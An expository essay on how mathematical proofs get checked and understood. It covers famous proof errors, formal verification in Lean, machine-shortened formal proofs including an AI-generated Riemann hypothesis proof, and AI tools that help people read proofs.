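In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem short enough for any mathematician to read. It stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In the 1990s Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won a Fields Medal, published a paper with a false key lemma. Other mathematicians studied and used it, but Voevodsky found the mistake only in 1999–2000, while giving lectures at which Pierre Deligne checked every step. His earlier paper with Mikhail Kapranov contained a false theorem. Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample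 in 1998, but until 2013 Voevodsky remained convinced that the theorem was right. Economists took even longer to find the error in Tirole's paper.

Authors usually understand their own arguments better than anyone else. Yet the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how authors think a proof is complete, find a tiny error, and then find more while fixing it. Knowing how an argument should go can make it easier to miss a step that fails.

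In other cases, understanding a proof helped mathematicians find its errors or save what was sound. Nick Katz, a referee for Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, kept asking for explanations until he reached a question Wiles could not answer, which exposed a serious gap. About a year later, Wiles and Taylor repaired it with an approach that Wiles had earlier abandoned. They could not have done this without knowing the argument well. Heawood also saved part of Kempe's argument and used it to prove that five colours are enough for any map.

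Because these cases are famous, they cannot show how often understanding catches errors, but they suggest that understanding is more reliable for repairing a proof than for certifying one. A proof assistant's kernel has the opposite strengths, since it rejects false steps but doesn't show how to repair them.

Formally checking a proof can also help people understand it. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Peter Scholze used Lean to convince himself of a proof he had produced with Dustin Clausen. Scholze said afterwards that formalising the proof had clarified why it worked.

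### Making machine proofs readable

Computational Complexity also explains the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human version. In older projects it was often around 4, because human authors leave out routine steps. Alpöge's abandoned prose version exceeded 250,000 pages. At 40 lines a page, that is about 10 million lines, compared with 17 million lines of Lean, so the factor is only about 1.7. This suggests the prose was closer to a transcript of the formal proof than an explanation of it.

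One way to make a formal proof easier to understand is to shorten it. Hales mentions an AI-generated proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that people and programs later shortened. In *ProofOptimizer* (2025), Gu and colleagues trained a language model to simplify Lean proofs, using Lean to check that each shorter version was still valid. Sernau and colleagues went further and rewrote the Riemann proof.

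| Formal proofs | Measured shortening |
| --- | --- |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | About 500,000 lines to 200,000 (60%) |
| *ProofOptimizer*, school competition problems | 87% |
| *ProofOptimizer*, Putnam problems | 57% |
| *ProofOptimizer*, 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | 49% |
| Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge to Sernau | About 17 million lines to 76,000 (99.6%) |

A person reading one line a second could finish Sernau's version in under three working days. But a shorter proof can be harder to follow. Some Lean tactics replace twenty visible steps with one command, which shortens the file but hides the reasoning.

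Experts can also rewrite an argument so that people can understand it. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did this with a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points of a network. Aaronson quotes them as saying that AI generated the main ideas, and that they verified the work and then simplified it. This took three specialists who already knew the problem well.

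The Riemann proof is harder to explain because it draws on so many subjects. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that it uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years. *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by Zador, offers an automatically generated map of the fields the proof uses and the links between them. Zador, who is not a mathematician, warns readers to be careful with it. The map may help a specialist decide where to start, but it does not explain why any step works.

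AI systems can also help people read proofs. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model to state precisely what one component of the unique games proof achieves, and it assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, hopes that research on how programmers understand unfamiliar code will also help, since a Lean proof is a kind of program. In the 1980s, Letovsky recorded programmers thinking aloud as they maintained software. A line count can't show whether a rewritten proof is easier to follow, but similar recordings of mathematicians could.

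Mathematicians have had little incentive to do this work, because careers depend mainly on proving new theorems. Sanderson proposes giving a novel and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that traditionally goes to the proof of an open problem.
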